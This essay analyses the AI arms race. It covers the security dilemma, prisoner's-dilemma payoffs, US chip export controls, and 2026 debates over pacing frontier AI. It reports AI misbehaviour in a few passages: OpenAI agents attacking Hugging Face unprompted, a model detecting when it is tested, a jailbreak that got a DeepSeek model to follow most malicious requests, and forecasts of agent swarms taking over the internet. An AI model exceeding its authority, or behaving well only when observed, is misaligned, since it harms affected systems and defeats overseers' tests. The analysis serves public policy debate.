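# Preventing an AI arms race: can advanced AI be both innovative and controllable?

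## What an AI arms race is, and what it means to control AI

In an arms race, two or more states compete to build up their armed forces because each fears that another will become stronger. In an AI arms race, states or companies speed up AI development because they fear a rival will get ahead. Since the mid-2010s, people have used the phrase for both the development of autonomous weapons and the wider contest to build the most capable general-purpose AI. This wider contest is chiefly between the United States and China and among a few American companies, and it now costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it private money.

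An AI arms race is a contest to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building these models takes compute, meaning chips and the processing that runs on them. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Many people think this contest is unusually dangerous because of misalignment and recursive self-improvement. Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers intended. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. If it works well, a lead of a few months might widen by itself.

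### The security dilemma

International-relations scholars explain many arms races with the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. It describes how states can enter an arms race even if none of them wants a war. A state that arms purely to defend itself makes its neighbour less safe, because the neighbour can see the weapons but not the intention behind them. The neighbour then arms in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

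The naval race between Britain and Germany, from 1897 to 1914, is a standard example of an arms race. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a battle fleet so large that Britain would not risk fighting it. Britain imported much of its food by sea, so its governments saw that fleet as a threat to national survival and built more ships. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them all obsolete. Britain lost the advantage of its large existing fleet, and Germany could start again nearly level. In 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly building ahead of schedule and decided to build eight of the new ships in one year instead of four. The extra German ships did not appear when the Admiralty had forecast. After the First World War, the victors began another naval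 race among themselves, which they halted for a time with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Scholars still disagree on whether arms races make war more likely.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when a rival cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. This distinction is hard to draw with AI. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and anyone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Charles Glaser, who has written at length on arms races, thinks that many of them wasted money and raised the risk of war, but that a state which wants only security can be right to race if attack has the advantage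 or if a new technology wipes out its lead.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The fear is almost the same with AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and said that "every month counts". The AI race may be harder to settle than the naval one, because without a target any lead can look too small. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister for the British navy, announced a target of 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

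Other parts of the comparison fit badly. The naval race was between governments, whereas the leading AI developers are companies that compete with one another as well as with China. Their product, unlike a battleship, is also mostly civilian. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), El Financiero's Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. Price is part of the attraction. When Businessweek had seven models build the same fictional coffee shop online, most of the sites worked fully, but the work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A government will hurt its own firms if it treats such trade as a weapons programme, but it may miss the military uses of the same models if it treats it purely as trade.

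The largest difference is that a frontier model, unlike a dreadnought, may endanger its owner as well as its owner's rivals. Britain could control its battleships, but a country that won an AI race could still be harmed by its own model if the model were misaligned and its developers could not correct it.

### Two developers, two choices

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why developers who would all prefer caution may still hurry. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two developers, A and B, each can be careful and finish its safety work before a release, or be fast and cut that work short. Neither can hold the other to a choice. The table scores each pair of choices for both developers, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, with A's score first.

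| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A scores 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast, because it reaches the market first. If B is fast, A scores 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. So A does better by being fast, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose to be fast and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by being careful. Exchanging promises to be careful does not help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own.

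This result depends entirely on the scores, which represent what the developers believe. Suppose both think that a model built in haste might well escape its makers' control, so that being fast against a careful rival is worth only 2.5. The other scores stay the same, and a careful developer with a hasty rival still gets 1, because the rival's model endangers it anyway. Each developer now does best by matching the other, being careful if the other is careful and fast if the other is fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mistrust is the obstacle to caution in a stag hunt, and a reliable way to check on the rival might be enough to remove it. With the scores in the table, checking would not be enough, and someone would also have to make haste less rewarding.

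Real developers choose again with every AI model, which helps restrain them because a rival can respond to one rushed release by rushing its own next model. But that works only if developers can see what their rivals are doing. A training run inside a data centre is much harder to observe than a battleship, which stood on a slipway for months where a naval attaché could count it. The table also omits the likelihood of a disaster and the cost of safety work, which fuller formal models of racing include.

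### Technical control and political control

"Control" has two meanings in this debate, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Technical control is people's ability to make an AI system do what they intend, and to correct or stop it. Political control is the ability of governments and societies to decide how fast developers build AI and how people use it.

Technical and political control of AI can exist separately. A company might train a model that follows every instruction, while no legislature has any say over when it goes on sale. A government could also have full legal power over a project whose system nobody knows how to correct. The release of GPT-6 Cyber falls somewhere in between. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limited the model to security customers it had approved. This is a real restriction on use, but OpenAI chose it, and a company can usually drop a restriction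 it adopted voluntarily.

The distinction matters because people often answer a worry about technical control with an argument about political control. For example, one person may worry that engineers cannot yet restrain a system more capable than themselves, and another may reply that the United States must get to advanced AI before an authoritarian government does. Both may be right, but the reply is about who will decide how the technology is used, and the worry is about whether people can control it at all. A faster race makes both kinds of control harder, since it leaves engineers less time for tests and legislators less time to pass laws, but a remedy for one need not help the other. Putting all frontier development into a single government project, for instance, would give that government a great deal of political control but would not by itself make any model safer.

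### From the 2015 letter to the turn of 2026

The first widely noticed warning of an AI arms race was an open letter about weapons, which AI and robotics researchers published in July 2015 through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. They predicted a global arms race if any major military power pressed ahead with AI weapons. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but states have not agreed on one.

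Two years later the contest had widened to AI as a whole. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth about $150 billion. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "ruler of the world". The United States responded to China's ambitions in part with export controls on advanced chips, starting in 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the rivalry among companies became as visible as that among states.

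In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, this time asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading developer paused, and that July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

In October 2026, El Financiero reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, but that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to go along. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a slowdown in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". It was striking that the request now came from the companies themselves, but it is harder to find a change in what they did next. Amar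 Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted twelve new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, bringing their total for the year to 44. Some of these were light, cheap models, so the count is a poor measure of how fast the frontier moves, but it rules out a general pause in releases.

### The competitors at the end of 2026

Who leads depends on the measure. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with a score of 65. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite from the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models tie at about 174, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at about a twentieth of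 the cost, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four others on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

Commentators disagree about which two companies are the main contenders. Parekh names Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic and Google, because Anthropic has raised $107 billion through its stock-market listing and a private placement, and had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion. The revenue comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners as revenue while OpenAI excludes the partners' share, as Mint's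 *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* explains.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put over $210 billion into capital investment in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Much of this money pays for data centres that serve customers, so the total does not measure spending on frontier research. Investors have begun to balk, and the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in a single day after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). If the cost of capital slows the race, it will do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

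Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading AI developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times the computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months and estimates that it would be thirteen to fourteen if Chinese developers could not follow American work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), instead reports a difference in performance of around 3 per cent. On a test where every good model scores near the maximum, a few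 points can represent months of work, so the better guide is probably the estimates in months, which put China close behind the United States.

### Four answers

Some people want the United States and its allies to keep or widen their lead in AI, arguing that if they stopped, a rival would continue and set the terms for everyone. Advocates of pacing want developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Others think voluntary slowing is too weak or too easily undone. They call for an international agreement to slow or halt frontier development, with verification so that each party can check on the others without having to trust them. Some critics argue that AI is not a race with a finish line, and that governments that treat it as one create the danger they fear.

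## The case for staying ahead of rivals

The strongest case for staying ahead of rivals starts from the danger of advanced AI. Its supporters argue that if a technology this powerful is coming anyway, a government they trust should get it first, early enough to have time to be careful. The argument has four premises.

1. Someone will build very advanced AI, even if one country or company decides not to.
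2. The first to build it will gain a large and lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. A developer with a long lead has time for safety work, and a developer in a close race does not.
4. Rivals would not keep an agreement to slow down or stop.

If all this is true, a country that holds back alone does not make the world safer, because a rival will build the technology anyway and may rush ahead without testing it. A treaty would not help either, because it would restrain only the party that kept it. The safest remaining course is to lead by a large enough margin. This argument fails if coming second did a country little harm, since nobody would then need to hurry, or if rivals would keep a treaty, since a treaty would then be safer than a race.

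Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He argued that only a "healthy lead" would give democracies a "margin of error" in the period around superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all fields).

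Members of the Trump administration put it more bluntly. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). A few days later President Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help address the risks (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

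Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, explains in more detail how winning would lead to safety. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have "breathing room" to set the rules. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has gained an advantage by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since cheap Chinese models compete with its own. The paper also came out in the month of Trump's visit to China, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing "no coincidence". These are reasons to check the paper's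 claims about Chinese rivals against other evidence, though they don't make its argument wrong.

### What the leader would gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing seldom use the term, but they describe something close to it. Aschenbrenner expects a decisive economic and military advantage, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written about "robust military superiority".

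Anthropic describes several routes to such an advantage. A government could deploy a new capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks. AI could speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI became a lead in other technologies. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and capable AI might remove that limit.

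The paper's most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find ways into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

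This is good evidence that a lead of a few months can matter, but weaker evidence that the advantage would last, because defenders can repair the flaws and followers can build similar models. A lasting advantage requires a lead that grows by itself, which depends mostly on recursive self-improvement. People who hold this view disagree about how final the result would be. Trump said in September that there would be a winner, a loser and probably no second place, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest. Some critics doubt that coming first brings any benefit.

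### Why they do not expect an agreement

Aschenbrenner, as quoted in *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government can take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only if it believes superintelligence is possible, and that such a government will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. In a tight race, each party would therefore be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to be tempted too. He calls breaking the treaty "breakout" and thinks it would be too easy.

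Aschenbrenner thought that a clear American lead could make a later non-proliferation agreement possible. Anthropic likewise expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. Bessent has said that China is willing to discuss AI only because America leads, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026). The two governments have held talks, but that does not show how much they can restrain each other. But bargaining from a lead requires the weaker party to accept its position. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", as NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reported.

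### The same reasoning in Beijing

Chinese planners reached similar conclusions before most American politicians did. The State Council's plan of July 2017 described AI as a new focus of international competition and a strategic technology on which national security would depend. It told officials to build a "first-mover advantage". In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. These documents cite growth, security and independence from foreign suppliers as reasons for moving fast, whereas the idea that a lead allows time for safety work is mainly American.

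A Chinese official could make three of the four premises about the United States. Americans who hold this view reply that the two governments are not equivalent. Anthropic points to China's use of facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang, and Bessent told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. That is a serious reason to prefer an American lead, but it will not persuade Chinese officials. Because of the security dilemma, a plan to lead by 12 to 24 months has to work even as China responds to it.

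### Export controls

Export controls on chips are the main tool for keeping a lead. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, nearly all of them in the United States and allied countries. Washington can therefore limit how many China gets. According to Anthropic, a developer with fewer chips trains smaller models, serves fewer customers, and runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer of the improvements that would let it do more with the chips it has.

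The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They cover advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. The bureau announced further rules in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) to stop China from making such chips itself. Exporters need a licence, and officials normally refused licences for China under a "presumption of denial".

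In December 2025 Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, a chip that is now two generations behind the company's best. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, that its shipments to China will stay below half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

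People who agree that America should lead disagree about whether to sell H200 chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Anthropic wants tighter controls because it says compute is what Chinese developers lack most. Beijing has also restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

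Chinese companies can use AI chips without importing them by renting computing power in Singapore or Malaysia. Until recently, American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

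On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to the combined total for linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several sites. The rule also covers chips already in place if the operator later starts to serve such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also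 lists the United Arab Emirates.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 750 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. If 750 H200s ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. A Chinese company that stays below the limit cannot train a frontier model in any one overseas data centre, or in several linked ones. The weak point is enforcement, because the licence requirement depends on what the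 supplier knows about the customers of a data centre in another country.

### How large the lead is, and what caused it

America's lead over China looks much larger in chips than in models. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle, so 80,000 Hours' estimate of a sixteenfold American advantage in total computing power is probably a better guide. On models, Anthropic says only that American systems are "at least several months ahead", which is consistent with the estimates of six to nine months from 80,000 Hours, ChinaTalk and Ahmed.

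In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power equals roughly 21 months to two years of growth, yet the models are only about half a year apart. The two figures need not match exactly, because total computing power is not the same as the size of the largest training run, but the difference is large.

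Anthropic attributes the missing lead to evasion. One route is smuggling. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Another is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. If Anthropic is right, closing these routes could restore much of the missing lead, and its target of 12 to 24 months is about what the calculation would predict. But the lead would also fall short of the calculation if compute mattered less than Anthropic thinks, or if Chinese engineers had learned to get more out of less compute.

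The gap between the countries matters beyond China because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A half-year lead over these models is therefore also a half-year lead over any criminal group with enough hardware. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now tend to keep their best models private, which would lengthen the lead over such groups.

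Anthropic attributes the lead mainly to export controls and the inventiveness of American and allied chip companies. The best evidence of the controls' effect is testimony from Chinese executives, who name the shortage of compute as a chief obstacle and blame the controls for it. They have little reason to flatter American policy, though they may have reason to overstate the shortage to get help from their own government. The controls have probably left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had.

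It is much harder to show that the controls caused America's lead in models. American companies were ahead before October 2022, and they have far more money to spend. Nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to American chips over the same four years. Because the controls have leaked so much, critics can cite the half-year gap as proof that they do little, while supporters can say it would be much larger if Washington enforced them. The November rule may offer a better test. Its deadline for existing data centres falls in mid-February 2027, and if rented compute is as important as Anthropic believes, Chinese models should start to fall further behind in the year or so after that.

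The leaks also weaken the premise that someone else will build advanced AI regardless. Bessent has used this premise to argue against a pause, saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." If Chinese developers keep up largely by copying American models, they would have less to copy once American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that the gap would roughly double if Chinese developers could not follow American work. China would probably still build advanced AI, but later than it would if American companies kept going.

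### Spending the lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it for safety, and a larger lead leaves more time for caution. Aschenbrenner wrote that the difference between a lead of one or two years and a lead of one or two months would "really matter". His example was spending an extra six months, at the critical moment, on research into making the system do what people intend. If China kept up its pace, those six months would cut a US lead of six and a half months to about two weeks, and the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for to 6 to 18 months.

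A country far enough ahead to slow down for safety will not necessarily do so. Every month of delay shortens its lead by a month, and the people most anxious to have a lead are likely to be the least willing to reduce it. Trump said in September that "we don't want to stifle growth" and gave the lead over China as a reason to avoid restrictions. Even in Anthropic's hopeful version of 2028, the American lead is still growing, which means that the country has not yet given up much of it for safety. And if people in Washington cannot say how large a lead would be enough, as Qian found, they also cannot say when the country should start slowing down.

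A further problem is that rival companies share the American lead. The United States may be half a year ahead of China, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models tie on Epoch AI's index. Neither company can take six months for safety work without falling behind the other, however far behind the Chinese are. To use the national lead for safety work, the American companies would have to slow down together, or their government would have to make them. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the leading laboratories. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, found that commercial deals and looser export controls had diverged from the security response he predicted. The reviewers also thought that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems had weakened his optimism about safety.

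Defenders of the view can fairly reply that although a leader may waste its lead, a follower has none to use. If the United States were six months behind China, the most capable system in the world would be Chinese, and its safety would depend on Chinese developers. Extra safety work in American laboratories would not delay it. Anthropic's evidence on this point is not reassuring. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. However, the test measured resistance to misuse, and developers might still be unable to correct a model that refuses malicious requests.

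Only a leader can choose to delay advances at the frontier, but a follower can influence that choice, because the leader is hurrying partly out of fear of the follower. If China visibly slowed down, the American lead would grow, and American developers could take more time over safety with less risk of being overtaken. The same would be true if the United States were behind and slowed down. A follower's restraint is useless only if the leader would race at full speed whatever its rival did.

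## The case for slowing down without stopping

No American company can use the country's lead in AI to make time for safety work by itself, so advocates of pacing want the leading developers to slow down together. Like people who want the United States to stay ahead, most of them expect great benefits from advanced AI and do not want authoritarian governments to build it first. But they think AI capabilities are now growing faster than anyone can make them safe.

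### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary. The letter called this "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), and it did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

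The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nearly half of all signatories worked at Anthropic, while 191 worked at Google, a far larger company. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatories and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. Willison later gave a total of 1,324. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

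Critics immediately objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief lists this objection alongside charges of virtue signalling and naivety about China. The signatories answered that no company could slow down alone without falling too far behind its rivals. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it explains why they went to a government, but it does not excuse a company from taking the less demanding precautions it could manage alone.

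### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei (2026) made the fullest case for pacing six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for thinking that investment in safety was no longer enough without a slowdown. One, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

Some researchers doubted this when Anthropic first raised it. In June, Anthropic described a future system that could design its own successor without help in *When AI builds itself*, but conceded that "we are not there yet". Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train". Better evidence came in November, when METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the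 company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers only one company, but it came from outsiders and supports Amodei's claim.

His other reason was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had told them to. The damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own forecast, and the incident is much stronger evidence of the misalignment than of how soon agents will be that capable.

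He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), longer testing and better discipline in how companies operate. He also wants time for the public to debate how people should use the technology, which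 is a matter of political rather than technical control.

But next year's models will teach researchers still more than this year's, so the same reasoning could justify waiting again. Amodei's argument therefore also depends on his claim that next year's models may be dangerous. The extra time is also less useful if tests stop working. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass many of them.

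### Evaluators, democracies and the rest of the world

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The first is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

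Evaluators are needed because companies choose what to publish about themselves. Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this to mean that a long document can still be incomplete. Evaluators would also make promises between companies more credible. If each company would slow down provided the other did (a stag hunt), a trusted observer inside both might be enough to slow them down. For that to work, the evaluators must be free to tell outsiders what they find.

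Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and it was working with evaluators by the end of November. Mowshowitz says the evaluators have received less access than promised. He accepts that the companies are doing something useful, but says they have trade secrets to protect and find full access expensive and annoying.

Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wants governments to require this, but because laws take time, he also wants companies to start on voluntary standards now. The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In the meantime, he would keep the chip controls and strengthen protection against the theft and copying of American models.

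### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
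2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models and can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators get access to every frontier company.
4. A developer waits before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Authorities can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

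Amodei had already argued in June that the government should have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The waiting period was new, and Parekh thinks no other head of a frontier company had proposed a legal limit like it. Noahpinion, an economics blog, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over pacing.

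Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At the harmless end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data or to make their chips calculate more efficiently. At the other end is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and the successor builds another, without anyone intervening or understanding what is going on. He says AI cannot do this yet but may soon. To separate the two, he proposes that for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer could not use it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen this delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the loop from accelerating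 out of control while people study the new model.

A fixed delay slows a fast development cycle much more than a slow one. If a company needs 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to at most 270 days and cut the speed by up to a third. If AI reduced the building time to 10 days, the same wait would stretch the cycle to as much as 100 days and cut the speed by up to nine-tenths. However good the models became, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The real effect would be smaller, since the developer's staff and its older models could keep working during the wait.

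The law would need definitions that Amodei's outline leaves to others. It would have to define how much better a model must be to count as "significantly" more capable. Otherwise, a developer could make many small improvements and never trigger the wait. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new yardstick for capability based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A similar yardstick might work here. The law would also have to separate research on capabilities from research on safety, which is harder. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher.

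Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that obeyed every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

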